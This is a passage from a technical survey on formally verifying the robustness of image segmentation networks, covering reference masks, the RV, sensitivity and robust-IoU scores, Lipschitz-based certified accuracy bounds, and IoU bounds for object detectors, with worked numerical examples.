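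For an object $w$ pixels wide and a shift of $t$ pixels, with $t$ no larger than $w$, the perfect network's score against the unmoved mask is $(w-t)/(w+t)$. With a shift of 2 pixels, the score is 0.96 for a car 100 pixels wide but 0 for a pole 2 pixels wide. The mistake can also be hard to see in an overall score. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, shifting the 10 by 10 object by 2 pixels changes only 40 labels, so the perfect network agrees with the unmoved mask on 99.6 percent of the pixels.

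| Change | Reference for the altered image |
|---|---|
| Dimming, contrast, hue | The original mask |
| Blur, sharpening | The original mask, with care at object borders |
| Shift, rotation, scaling | The original mask, moved in the same way |
| New scene from a renderer | A mask drawn from the same scene description |

A moving reference is harder to encode because the correct label of a pixel depends on the parameter. For whole-pixel shifts, the engineer can list the cases and give each its own reference mask. For fractional shifts from 0 to 2 pixels, the reference changes at 0.5 and 1.5 if each pixel takes the label that covers most of it. Splitting the range at these two points gives three proofs, each with a fixed mask. Rotation is harder to split this way because border pixels change labels at different angles. The engineer can instead divide the angles into small intervals and accept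 either label for the few pixels whose reference label changes within an interval.

#### Borders between objects

Images and masks also need different interpolation rules. Pixel values in an image can be averaged, but the numbers in a mask only identify classes. If road is class 1, pedestrian 2 and building 3, the average of road and building would be pedestrian. A moved mask must therefore take each label from the nearest original pixel.

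This choice is arbitrary wherever a moved pixel lies half on one object and half on another. If the 10 by 10 object shifts right by half a pixel, the columns at its left and right edges are each half object and half background. If ties always take the label on one side, the reference mask stays 10 columns wide. A network that labels both mixed columns as object produces 11 columns and gets an IoU of 100/110, or 0.91, even though its answer is as reasonable as the reference. The property should accept both labels at such pixels or exclude them, again with a separate rule for thin objects such as poles.

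#### Pixels that enter and leave the frame

Shifting an image right by 2 pixels pushes the two rightmost columns out of the image and leaves two empty columns on the left. Mohapatra and colleagues note that one can fill such gaps with black or repeat the edge pixels, and they use the second method for rotation. The filled pixels have no true label in either case, so the output property should exclude them. In an image 2,048 pixels wide, two columns are about 0.1 percent of the area. Rotating a square image by 10 degrees leaves about 7 percent of it to be filled, mostly in the corners.

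The black wedges remain in the network's input even when the score excludes them, and they can affect the network's labels for nearby pixels. A counterexample may therefore be caused by the wedges, which no camera would produce. If the original photograph is larger than the network's input, the engineer can avoid this by cropping the input from the middle of the photograph. The moved frame then contains real scenery where the wedges would have been, and the larger photograph's annotation supplies its labels.

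The specification also needs a rule for objects that leave the frame. If a pedestrian 2 pixels wide is at the right edge, shifting the image 2 pixels to the right removes the pedestrian, and the shifted mask correctly contains none. If no other pedestrian remains, the mIoU again depends on the rule for absent classes.

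## Scoring a mask when some pixels may change

The strictest output property for a mask requires every pixel to keep its label over the whole input set. A street scene of 2048 by 1024 pixels has about 2.1 million labels, and a single changed label makes the property false. The property is therefore false both for a network in which ten labels can change and for one in which 10,000 can.

Some of these losses are nearly unavoidable. Along the border between a road and a pavement, the two leading logits are almost equal, so a small perturbation can reverse their order. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows a certified network that abstains on ambiguous pixels, which lie where several classes meet. Pal and colleagues add that a cluster of pixels with the same label, rather than any single pixel, determines which object a mask shows, so they conclude that the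 robustness property for classifiers does not apply directly to segmentation.

The strict property can still suit a few dozen pixels that all matter, such as those inside a traffic light. For whole masks, researchers count the pixels that keep their labels, or measure how much of each class is preserved.

### The classes possible at each pixel

Tran and colleagues, who were the first to verify segmentation networks, compute a reachable set for the logits and use it to find which classes each pixel could receive. They built this method into the tool NNV. The paper *NNV* describes the ImageStar, the kind of set the tool uses for images. An ImageStar is a central image plus a weighted sum of other images, much like the sums that describe dimming. The weights can vary within limits set by linear conditions.

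Convolution and average pooling are linear operations, so the verifier can apply them to each image in the sum without losing precision. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area, and ReLU layers take most of the computing time. At each ReLU, the verifier must check whether the input's possible values include both positive and negative numbers. An exact check requires solving a linear program, which means finding the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear conditions.

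Suppose a neuron receives the input $1.2 - a - b$, where the weights $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1 and an earlier layer has added the condition $a + b \le 1$. Solving a linear program with this condition shows that the input is at least 0.2, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged. A quick estimate that ignores the condition gives a range from −0.8 to 1.2. The verifier must then allow for both negative and positive inputs, so it encloses the ReLU's output in a triangle. When the input is 0.2, the triangle permits any output from 0.2 to 0.6, although the true output is 0.2.

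Relaxed reachability lets the user choose what share of these programs to solve, and NNV uses quick estimates for the rest. In VeriVITAL's tutorial, the relaxation factor runs from 0 (most precise) to 1 (fastest), and the example sets it to 0.5. Skipping programs cannot make a proof wrong, because the estimates still contain the true ranges, but it makes the reachable set larger, which leaves more pixels undecided. Tran and colleagues report that relaxation saves significant time for networks in which ReLU layers dominate the analysis.

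At the end of the network, the verifier collects the classes whose logit could be the largest at each pixel. If it knows only a lower bound $\underline{y}$ and an upper bound $\overline{y}$ for each logit, this set is

$$pc(i,j) = \{\,\ell : \overline{y}(i,j,\ell) \ge \max_k \underline{y}(i,j,k)\,\}$$

Take a pixel with these bounds:

| Class | Lowest logit | Highest logit | Possible label? |
|---|---|---|---|
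| Road | 2.00 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Pedestrian | 1.45 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Pavement | 1.20 | 1.90 | No |

Road always scores at least 2.00, so pavement can never have the highest score, but pedestrian might. If road were the only class that could score highest, and it were also the reference label, the pixel would be proved robust.

#### Results on handwritten digits

Tran and colleagues tested their method on small images, including those in M2NIST, which measure 64 by 84 pixels and contain up to three handwritten digits. A segmentation network usually shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. Tran and colleagues found that networks were more robust and easier to verify, without losing accuracy, if they used average pooling to shrink the image, transposed convolution (which spreads each value over several pixels) to enlarge it, and few ReLU layers.

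Two of these networks were later run in NNV on a single M2NIST image with some randomly chosen pixels brightened. One used transposed convolution and the other dilated convolution, whose kernels have gaps so that they take in a wider area:

| Network | Pixels proved robust | Sensitivity | Robust IoU | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution | 98.14% | 2.00 | 72.8% | 7 s |
| Dilated convolution | 97.2% | 3.04 | 57.8% | 55 s |

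The result fits the general finding, although one image is weak evidence for it. Pal and colleagues plot near-perfect figures for three MNIST networks, two of them from the 2021 study, but these figures come from a very mild attack. It darkened at most five pixels by one grey level out of 255, so the figures imply little about stronger attacks.

### Three scores for a partly proved mask

The robustness value, or RV, is the percentage of pixels proved to keep their label over the whole input set:

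$$\text{RV} = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{robust}}}{N_{\text{pixels}}}$$

An RV of 95 percent guarantees that every altered image keeps at least 95 percent of its labels. The share each image actually keeps can be much higher, because different alterations may affect different pixels. If each of ten alterations changed a different label in a ten-pixel mask, the RV would be 0, but every altered image would keep nine of its ten labels.

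RV also depends on the verifier. Raising the relaxation factor can lower the same network's RV, so comparing two networks fairly requires using the same tool and settings for both.

Robustness sensitivity, or RS, divides the number of pixels without a proof by the number of input pixels under attack:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{N_{\text{non-robust}} + N_{\text{unknown}}}{N_{\text{attacked}}} = \frac{N_{\text{pixels}}}{N_{\text{attacked}}}\left(1 - \frac{\text{RV}}{100}\right)$$

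The second form holds when every pixel is robust, non-robust or unknown and the mask has as many pixels as the image. It shows that the only information RS adds to RV is the size of the attack. Readers can also use it to check published figures. In the M2NIST run, an RV of 98.14 percent leaves 100 of the 5,376 pixels unproved, so an RS of 2 implies 50 attacked pixels. The figures for the dilated network also fit 50. The published description gives 150, which would make the RS values about 0.7 and 1.0 respectively.

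Robust IoU compares the reference mask with the mask after verification, class by class, and averages the results:

$$R_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{p=1}^{L} \text{IoU}_p$$

Pal and colleagues describe this as the average over "all labels that remain robust under the attack". They don't specify in this description whether $L$ counts all the classes the network can predict, the classes in the reference mask, or those in either mask. They also don't specify how to treat an undecided pixel, which has several possible labels. A worst-case bound would use the labels that lower the score most, but other rules are possible.

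### How the averaging rule changes a verdict

Pal and colleagues illustrate the scores with an image of 4 by 4 pixels. The network labels three pixels as the digit 1 and the other thirteen as background (B):

```
B B 1 B
B B 1 B
B B 1 B
B B B B
```

Two pixels of the image have a brightness of 254, and the attack may lower each to 253. The example assumes that the network then labels two background pixels as the digit 7. Fourteen of the sixteen pixels keep their label, so the RV is 0.875 as a fraction. The sensitivity is the number of mislabeled pixels divided by the number of attacked pixels, which is 2/2 = 1.

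For the IoU of the background, the two masks share 11 pixels, and 13 pixels are background in at least one of them, so the result is 11/13. The digit 1 is unchanged and scores 1. The digit 7 appears only in the attacked mask and scores 0. Pal and colleagues average these three values and get 0.615. The network knows eleven classes, ten digits and the background, so other averages are possible:

| Averaging rule | Calculation | Robust IoU | At least 0.8? |
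|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in either mask | (11/13 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 0.615 | No |
| Classes in the reference mask | (11/13 + 1) / 2 | 0.923 | Yes |
| All eleven classes, absent ones scored 0 | (11/13 + 1) / 11 | 0.168 | No |
| All eleven classes, absent ones scored 1 | (11/13 + 1 + 0 + 8) / 11 | 0.895 | Yes |
| Reference classes, weighted by size | (13 × 11/13 + 3 × 1) / 16 | 0.875 | Yes |

The example requires a robust IoU of at least 0.8. If we ignore errors in the file that encodes this limit, the same two wrong pixels fail the requirement under two of the rules and meet it under the other three.

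Scoring absent classes 0 makes the requirement impossible to meet for this image. Even the unaltered mask scores only 2/11, or 0.18, because it contains two of the eleven classes. Scoring them 1 allows a high score even when every label is wrong. If the network labelled all sixteen pixels as 7, the mask would score 8/11, or 0.73, from the eight absent classes alone.

Under the rule that Pal and colleagues use, the first stray pixel lowers the score sharply. With one pixel labelled 7 instead of two, the robust IoU would be 0.641, so most of the drop comes from a third class appearing at all, not from its size. In a million-pixel image with two classes, one such pixel lowers the score from 1 to about 0.67. This may explain their MNIST results, where the average robust IoU fell to about 0.97 although the verifier proved more than 99.98 percent of the pixels. If one image in ten has an unproved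 pixel that counts as an extra class, and each such image loses about a third of its score, the average falls by about 0.03.

The networks' mean IoU against the annotation is only 0.83 to 0.87 before any attack, so an average of 0.97 is further evidence that the researchers used the clean prediction as the reference.

Averaging over the reference classes is the most workable of these rules for a single image, as long as the report also gives the number of pixels that may turn into a class absent from the reference. Weighting by size would let the background dominate again. Pal and colleagues list one M2NIST network with a mean IoU of 0.621 and a weighted IoU of 0.946. Weighting can change the order of networks too:

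| M2NIST network | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| m2nist avg 24 | 97.07% | 0.832 | 0.947 |
| m2nist avg iou75 | 98.03% | 0.750 | 0.966 |

#### Pooling images before dividing

Scoring a whole test set requires another choice. One can add up the intersection and union pixels of a class over all images and divide once, or score each image and average the scores. Suppose one image shows a pedestrian of 9,900 pixels and another shows one of 100 pixels. If the network segments the large pedestrian perfectly and misses the small one entirely, the pooled IoU for pedestrians is 0.99, while the average over the two images is 0.5.

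*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* argues that pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU hide an important robustness problem because errors on small objects change both scores very little. It recommends also reporting mIoU averaged over images, which balances large and small objects better, particularly when most images contain only a few examples of some classes. This average still pools the objects within each image, so a large pedestrian can hide the loss of a small one beside it.

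### Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

All of these scores depend on how the verifier sorts the pixels. Hashemi and colleagues define three categories by what happens to a pixel's label over the input set:

- *Robust*: the label equals the clean prediction under every allowed perturbation.
- *Non-robust*: the label differs from the clean prediction under every allowed perturbation.
- *Unknown*: some perturbations change the label and others do not.

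Under the second definition, a pixel is non-robust only if its label differs from the clean prediction under every perturbation. If the input set contains the unaltered image, as every norm ball centred on that image does, no pixel can meet this condition, because the unaltered image produces the clean prediction. The non-robust category is then empty for any network, however fragile.

The 4 by 4 example has the same feature, because its input set runs from the original brightness of 254 down to 253. By this definition, the two pixels labelled 7 are "unknown", even though the example specifies their labels both with and without the attack.

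The non-robust category does have a use when the input set excludes the clean image. Hashemi and colleagues also study an attack that darkens bright pixels by at least a certain amount, and this set appears to exclude the original. Under this attack, a non-robust pixel's label differs from the clean prediction at every permitted level of darkening. But a small change to the limits can change a pixel's category. Suppose a pixel's label differs from the clean prediction whenever the image is at least 1 percent darker. The pixel is non-robust for darkening between 1 and 50 percent but unknown for darkening between 0 and 50 percent.

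#### Two meanings of "unknown"

Pal and colleagues use "unknown" differently, for a pixel on which the verifier reaches no conclusion. The procedure that Hashemi and colleagues run also produces unknowns of this kind. It takes the class with the highest lower bound on its logit and checks whether this bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the other classes. If not, the pixel is "unknown", even if no perturbation changes its label.

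Two pixels, A and B, can both have the bounds given earlier, with the road logit $r$ between 2.00 and 3.00 and the pedestrian logit between 1.45 and 2.45. The pedestrian logit is always $r - 0.55$ at pixel A and $4.45 - r$ at pixel B.

| | Road at 2.00 | Road at 3.00 | Can the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian logit at A | 1.45 | 2.45 | No |
| Pedestrian logit at B | 2.45 | 1.45 | Yes |

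The separate bounds are identical at A and B, so the procedure labels both pixels "unknown". The verifier is too imprecise to prove A robust, but a tighter method could. No verifier can prove B robust, because the network has a real counterexample there. RV and sensitivity both count the two pixels the same way.

An engineer needs to tell these cases apart, since better bounds would help with A, but only a better network or a narrower input set would help with B. Running the network on altered images can settle some of the "unknown" pixels, because any pixel whose label changes on one of these images is shown not to be robust. A useful report therefore counts the pixels proved to keep their label, those shown to change it, and those still undecided. If 95 percent are proved and 1 percent are shown to change, the share of robust pixels lies between 95 and 99 percent. This range assumes that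 the bounds hold with certainty, but the bounds of Hashemi and colleagues hold only with a stated probability.

### What equal scores can hide

An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 1,048,576 labels, so losing a pedestrian of 2,000 pixels lowers the RV by 0.19 percentage points. An RV of 99.8 percent is therefore compatible with either the complete disappearance of a person or 2,000 harmless changes along the edges of buildings.

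Suppose that the image contains a near pedestrian of 18,000 pixels and a distant one of 2,000, and that the network labels both correctly before the attack. The following attacks each change 2,000 labels, and the verifier proves all the other pixels robust:

| Effect of the attack | RV | Pedestrian IoU | Pedestrian pixels missed | Pedestrians lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The distant pedestrian becomes road | 99.81% | 0.90 | 10% | 1 of 2 |
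| A strip around the near pedestrian becomes road | 99.81% | 0.90 | 10% | 0 of 2 |
| A patch of road becomes pedestrian | 99.81% | 0.91 | 0% | 0 of 2 |

RV cannot distinguish any of these cases. The IoU for pedestrians barely can because, as Massena and colleagues explain, a class's IoU may fall in two ways. Correct pixels can leave the class, which makes the numerator smaller, or pixels from elsewhere can join it, which makes the denominator larger. A pedestrian's mask has an IoU of 0.5 whether it shrinks to half its size or doubles. In a braking system, the smaller mask may cause a collision and the larger one an unnecessary stop.

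Averaging over all classes weakens the signal further. In an image with 19 classes, the drop in pedestrian IoU from 1 to 0.90 lowers the mIoU by only about half a percentage point. The loss also counts the same whether the pedestrian's pixels are mislabeled as cyclist or as road, even though a car should brake for a cyclist but not for an empty road. An engineer can avoid treating these errors alike by merging "pedestrian" and "cyclist" into one class before scoring.

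Sensitivity can also mislead because it divides by the number of pixels the attack may change. If changing one input pixel can erase the distant pedestrian, the sensitivity is 2,000. If the attack may change all 1,048,576 pixels and erases the same pedestrian, the sensitivity is 0.002, about a million times lower for the same lost labels. When an attack covers the whole image, as in an ordinary norm ball, sensitivity is the unproved share of the mask.

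The denominator may also explain why sensitivity followed no consistent trend on MNIST as Pal and colleagues increased the attack from one pixel to five, even though RV and robust IoU fell steadily. A stronger attack increases both the number of unproved pixels and the number they are divided by, so the ratio can rise or fall. Sensitivity is informative mainly when attacks are the same size, for example when an engineer compares how far the effect of a single faulty camera pixel spreads in two networks.

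### Choosing a score for the task

#### Missed pixels of one class

When the main danger is failing to detect something, the share of its pixels that may be missed is more useful than IoU. For a class $k$, let $S_k$ be the pixels that have this class in the reference mask. A proved upper limit on the missed share is

$$\text{missed}_k \le 1 - \frac{\text{pixels of } S_k \text{ proved to keep class } k}{|S_k|}$$

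This limit suits pedestrians in front of a car, or a tumour in a screening test where a doctor looks at every suspicious scan. It does not penalise false detections, so a network can meet it by labelling the entire image as pedestrian. A second limit, on the pixels outside $S_k$ that may change to $k$, guards against that.

#### Errors along the outline

Other tasks depend on the exact outline. A surgeon may want to know how far a tumour extends, and a robot may need the edge of an object in order to grip it. Ordinary IoU is a weak measure for this purpose because the interior of a large object outweighs its border. Boundary IoU reduces the problem by comparing only narrow bands just inside the two outlines. If $G_d$ is the band of width $d$ inside the reference object and $P_d$ the band inside the predicted one, then

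$$\text{Boundary IoU} = \frac{|G_d \cap P_d|}{|G_d \cup P_d|}$$

The earlier examples of a pedestrian and a car whose outlines move outwards by one pixel show the difference. With a band two pixels wide, the results are:

| Object | Reference size | Predicted size | IoU | Boundary IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10 by 40 | 12 by 42 | 0.79 | 96/288 = 0.33 |
| Car | 100 by 60 | 102 by 62 | 0.95 | 316/948 = 0.33 |

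Boundary IoU gives a displacement the same value whatever the object's size. It also falls to a third when two outlines differ only as much as two careful human labellers' might, so the band has to be wider than the usual disagreement between labellers. In driving, a safety buffer around each object can absorb small border errors, so this score would penalise the changes that matter least.

A mask can also be an intermediate step in a measurement. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante et al., 2023) analyses segmentation networks that help an autonomous aircraft estimate its position and orientation during landing. Ideally, an engineer would limit the error in the final estimate, because a few wrong pixels near an important point may shift it more than many wrong pixels elsewhere. If the calculation after the network is too complicated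 to verify, the engineer needs a separate argument linking the pixel errors to the error in the estimate.

#### Objects found and lost

A count of objects best suits a planning system that requires every obstacle to be present in the mask but only roughly outlined. The output property might require that at least half the pixels of every pedestrian keep the label "pedestrian". A verifier that has already worked out the possible classes at each pixel can check this without a new proof, by testing whether at least half the pixels inside each pedestrian are proved. In the example with two pedestrians, the near one passes because the strip around it leaves 16,000 of its 18,000 pixels proved, and the distant one fails because none of its pixels are proved.

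Failing this check does not prove that an object can disappear, because different alterations may remove different parts of it. One alteration might remove only the left 60 percent of a pedestrian's pixels and another only the right 60 percent. Together they cover the whole pedestrian, so no pixel counts as proved, even though each alteration leaves 40 percent of the pixels intact. With a threshold of one third, the property would be true, but the count would fail to prove it.

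False objects need a separate limit. To find it, the engineer can mark every pixel that lies outside the reference pedestrians and has "pedestrian" among its possible classes, then group the marked pixels that touch. If the largest group has 40 pixels, no altered image can produce a separate false pedestrian of more than 40 pixels.

Counting objects requires masks that separate individual objects. Semantic segmentation gives all pedestrians the same label, so two people standing side by side can form a single region. If the farther person covers a fifth of that region and disappears from the predicted mask, 80 percent of the region remains and the property still holds. An annotation that outlines each person separately prevents this. The clean prediction can't serve as the reference instead, because it also merges neighbouring people.

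## Bounding the worst score an attacker can force

Different alterations may flip different pixels, so a count of pixels proved robust one by one can understate how much of the mask stays unchanged under any single attack. An engineer usually wants to know how low the score can fall on one altered image, and a lower bound on that score can be much higher than the count implies.

### Two questions about a score

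Massena and colleagues divide the problem into two questions. In the first, the attacker may move the image by at most a distance $\epsilon$, the budget, and the engineer asks how bad the score can get. Let $f$ be the network, $Y$ the annotation and $h$ a score for which higher is better. The *worst-case performance* on an image $X$ is

$$h_\epsilon(X,Y) = \min_{\lVert \tilde X - X\rVert_p \le \epsilon} h\big(f(\tilde X), Y\big)$$

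In the second question, the engineer fixes the damage and asks how large a budget the attacker needs to cause it. A function $\kappa$ equals 1 when the score is bad enough, for example when accuracy is below 80 percent. The *generalized robustness radius* is

$$R_\kappa(X,Y) = \inf\big\{\epsilon : \exists \tilde X,\ \lVert \tilde X - X\rVert_p \le \epsilon,\ \kappa\big[h(f(\tilde X),Y)\big] = 1\big\}$$

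The first suits an engineer who knows how large the disturbances will be, and the second one who knows what score the rest of the system needs. Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a network of practical size. Massena and colleagues compute lower bounds on both, so the true worst score is at least as good as the certified score, and the attacker needs at least the certified budget. Their experiments measure distance in the 2-norm.

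### From a logit margin to a pixel's radius

The bounds rest on the network's Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ that limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input:

$$\lVert f(X_1) - f(X_2)\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert X_1 - X_2\rVert_2$$

If $L = 1$, moving the image by 0.1 moves the complete list of logits by at most 0.1.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the most it can stretch any input. For an ordinary trained network, multiplying these numbers usually gives an $L$ much larger than the true constant, so the resulting guarantees are tiny. Designers therefore keep every layer's constant at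 or below 1 during training, which keeps the whole network's constant within the same limit.

Massena and colleagues did this for DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation architecture, and the constraint lowered its accuracy. On Cityscapes, the unconstrained network reached a pixel accuracy of 94.4 percent and an mIoU of 64.6 percent. The constrained version reached 92.1 and 51.8 percent when they trained it for accuracy alone, and its margins were still too small for useful guarantees. For the certified networks, they changed the training to get larger margins at lower accuracy. Network size is less of an obstacle for this approach than for solvers. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters.

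With $L$ known, one run of the network gives a guarantee for every pixel. Suppose a pixel's leading logits are 1.00 for road and 0.72 for pedestrian, a margin of 0.28. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the road logit by 0.14 and raise the pedestrian logit by 0.14, a change with a 2-norm of $0.14\sqrt{2} \approx 0.20$. In general, closing a margin $M$ takes a logit change of at least $M/\sqrt{2}$, so the image must move by at least $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$. The certified radius of a pixel $\omega$ is therefore

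$$R^\omega = \begin{cases} M^\omega / (\sqrt{2}\,L) & \text{if the clean label is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is already wrong} \end{cases}$$

Brau and colleagues give the same formula for classifiers and note that it guarantees a stable label, but not a correct one. The second line, which requires the annotation, makes the guarantee one about accuracy.

### One budget for the whole mask

An attacker who wants to flip many pixels has to do it with a single altered image. The Lipschitz bound covers the logits of all pixels together, so the total logit change is at most $L\epsilon$. Each pixel has its own logits, so the squared total is the sum of the squared changes at the individual pixels. Flipping pixel $\omega$ takes a change of at least $LR^\omega$ there. If one altered image makes all the pixels in a set $F$ wrong, then

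$$\sum_{\omega \in F} (R^\omega)^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

Finding the largest possible $F$ is a knapsack problem: packing as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Every wrong pixel lowers the accuracy by the same amount, so the best packing takes the lightest pixels first. If $N(\epsilon)$ pixels fit and the score covers a set $S$ of pixels, the certified accuracy is $1 - N(\epsilon)/|S|$.

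Take five pixels with radii 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The network already labels the first one wrongly.

| Next pixel's radius | Squared radius | Running total | Budget needed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0 |

The squared budget is 0.25² = 0.0625, which covers the first three pixels but not the fourth as well, so at least two of the five labels stay correct. Checking each pixel separately guarantees only the last label, because the other four radii are below 0.25.

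The stronger guarantee covers how many pixels stay correct, but not which ones. The attacker may be able to flip either of the pixels with radius 0.2, but not both, because flipping both would require 0.08, which exceeds the squared budget of 0.0625. An engineer who needs a particular pixel to keep its label still has to check that pixel's own radius.

The difference can be very large for large masks. Suppose all 1,048,576 pixels of a mask are correct and each has a radius of 0.01. With a budget of 0.1, no pixel can be certified on its own. But each flip uses 0.0001 of the squared budget, which is 0.01. One altered image can therefore flip at most 100 pixels, and the certified accuracy is 99.99 percent.

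#### Why the radii alone are not enough

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a list of certified radii alone gives no such gain. The radii guarantee only that each pixel keeps its label within its own distance, so a single image at distance $\epsilon$ might change the label of every pixel whose radius is smaller. The knapsack argument works only because $L$ limits the change in all the logits together.

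Suppose a network computes one pixel's logits with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and copies them to five pixels. If changing the image by 0.2 flips one of these pixels, it flips all five. Using $L = 1$ for the whole network would give each pixel a radius of 0.2 and wrongly imply that a budget of 0.25 can flip only one. Together, the five copies change $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ times as much as one copy, so the correct constant is 2.24. This reduces each radius to 0.089, and the bound then allows all five pixels to flip within the budget.

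Even with the correct constant, the bound is pessimistic because it counts every logit change of size $L\epsilon$ as possible, even if no image produces it. Real attacks on these networks did less damage than the certificates allow.

### Counting the pixels for a threshold

The same running totals answer the second question. If the attacker must make $n$ pixels wrong to reach the threshold, the certified budget is the square root of the sum of the $n$ smallest squared radii:

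$$R_\kappa \ge \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(R^{(k)}\big)^2}$$

where $R^{(1)} \le R^{(2)} \le \dots$ are the sorted radii.

The value of $n$ needs care. Massena and colleagues define success for the attacker as an accuracy below $\gamma$, but they print $n = \lceil \gamma |S| \rceil$, which is roughly the number of pixels that must stay *correct*. Accuracy falls below $\gamma$ as soon as more than $(1-\gamma)|S|$ pixels are wrong, so the count that fits their definition is

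$$n = \lfloor (1-\gamma)\,|S| \rfloor + 1$$

For the five pixels and $\gamma = 0.8$, the printed formula gives four wrong pixels and a certified budget of 0.30, while the consistent formula gives two wrong pixels and a budget of 0.10. Certifying 0.30 is unsafe because the bound no longer rules out an accuracy of 0.6 once the budget reaches 0.10. The printed formula overstates robustness for thresholds well above one half and understates it for thresholds well below. At one half, the two formulas' counts differ by at most one pixel.

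The budget an attacker needs also depends on whether accuracy must fall "below" a threshold or "at or below" it, and Massena and colleagues use both in their definitions. The clean accuracy in the example is exactly 0.8, so an attacker who only has to bring it to 0.8 or less needs no budget.

Their formula for stability contains the same slip, but their formula for the false negative rate does not, because there $\gamma$ is the share of pixels that the attacker wants the network to miss. The slip affects neither their certified accuracies, which answer the first question, nor their polyp results, which use the false negative rate.

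### Fitting other scores into the scheme

To certify a different score, the engineer changes which pixels count and what it costs to flip them:

| Score | Pixels that count | What the attacker pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | All, or a chosen region | A wrong label |
| False negative rate | Pixels of one class in the annotation | A missed pixel of that class |
| Stability | All, or one predicted object | Any change from the clean prediction |
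| Class IoU | All | A pixel that leaves the class or joins it |

The false negative rate is the share of a class's annotated pixels that the network misses. Let $S_1$ be the set of these annotated pixels. Under attack, the rate is at most $N(\epsilon)/|S_1|$, where the knapsack is restricted to $S_1$. This bound is at least as tight as counting every pixel without its own proof as missed.

For stability, a pixel that is wrong on the clean image no longer has a radius of zero, because changing its predicted label also requires changing the logits. Suppose the wrong pixel in the example has a stability radius of 0.3. The three smallest radii are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and a budget of 0.25 covers only the first two. The certified stability is therefore 0.6, compared with a certified accuracy of 0.4.

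#### Class IoU

IoU is harder because the attacker can lower it in two ways. Let $S_k$ be the pixels annotated as class $k$. If $p$ of them lose the label and $q$ pixels from elsewhere gain it, then

$$\text{IoU}_k = \frac{|S_k| - p}{|S_k| + q}$$

Both kinds of change count toward the same limit on the perturbation. Massena and colleagues try every number of removals that fits within the limit, starting with those that need the smallest perturbation. They use what remains of the limit for additions, in the same order, and keep the lowest IoU. Their appendix gives the perturbation needed for each change as a difference between logits. To match the radii for pixel accuracy, these differences must also be divided by $\sqrt{2}L$. Without the factor $\sqrt{2}$, the radii would be about 41 percent too large.

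Suppose a pedestrian covers four pixels, which cost 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 to remove. Three road pixels cost 0.1 each to turn into pedestrian, and the others cost too much. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker has these options:

| Pixels removed | Pixels added | Squared budget used (limit 0.0625) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.03 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.04 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

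The certified IoU is 0.40. The attack in the second row changes more pixels, so it lowers the overall accuracy further, but the attack in the third row lowers the IoU of this class further. The worst attack therefore depends on the score, and a certified accuracy and a certified IoU may refer to different altered images.

A quicker method would bound the numerator and denominator separately. The attacker can make either two removals or three additions, and counting both gives a lower bound of 2/7, or 0.29. This bound is valid, but it lets the attacker use the budget twice.

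#### The same problem with boxes

Object detectors draw a box around each object instead of labelling pixels, and verifiers that bound the IoU of these boxes face the same difficulty. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) start from a range for each edge of the predicted box. For example, the true box might be 10 by 10, and the predicted box might match it except at the right edge, which can lie 8 to 12 units from the left edge. The overlap is then between 80 and 100, and the predicted area is between 80 and 120. Bounding each part separately gives a lowest IoU of $80/(100 + 120 - 80)$, or 0.57, which combines the overlap of the narrowest box with the area of the widest. The true minimum is 0.80, when the predicted box is 8 units wide.

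The IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its true position, so the worst box has every edge at one end of its range. Cohen and colleagues therefore find the exact minimum by checking only these extreme boxes. On runway images with noise of up to 0.0006 per pixel value, this raised the share of boxes with a certified IoU of at least 0.5 from 2.8 to 75.0 percent, with the same network and the same bounds on its output.

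Ranges for the edges can still include impossible boxes. Many detectors predict a box's centre and size, and software calculates the edges from these. If the width is always 10 but the box can shift by 2 either way, either edge can move inwards by 2, but not both at once. Treating the edges as independent allows a box 6 wide with an IoU of 0.60, whereas the true minimum is 8/12, or 0.67. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, keep the limits on centre and size and show that the extreme IoU values always occur among 169 candidate boxes.

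They verified versions of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, three well-known detectors, on images with a single object. Their IoU bounds were more than 50 percent tighter than those from the method of Cohen and colleagues, but the overall verification results were similar. With the looser bounds, the verifier had to split the problem into more pieces, but each piece took less time.

### Using where the attacker changes the image

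*Collective certificates* use the location of the changes in the image, which the Lipschitz argument does not. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2021) proposed the first one. It starts from the receptive field of each output, which is the part of the input that can affect that output.

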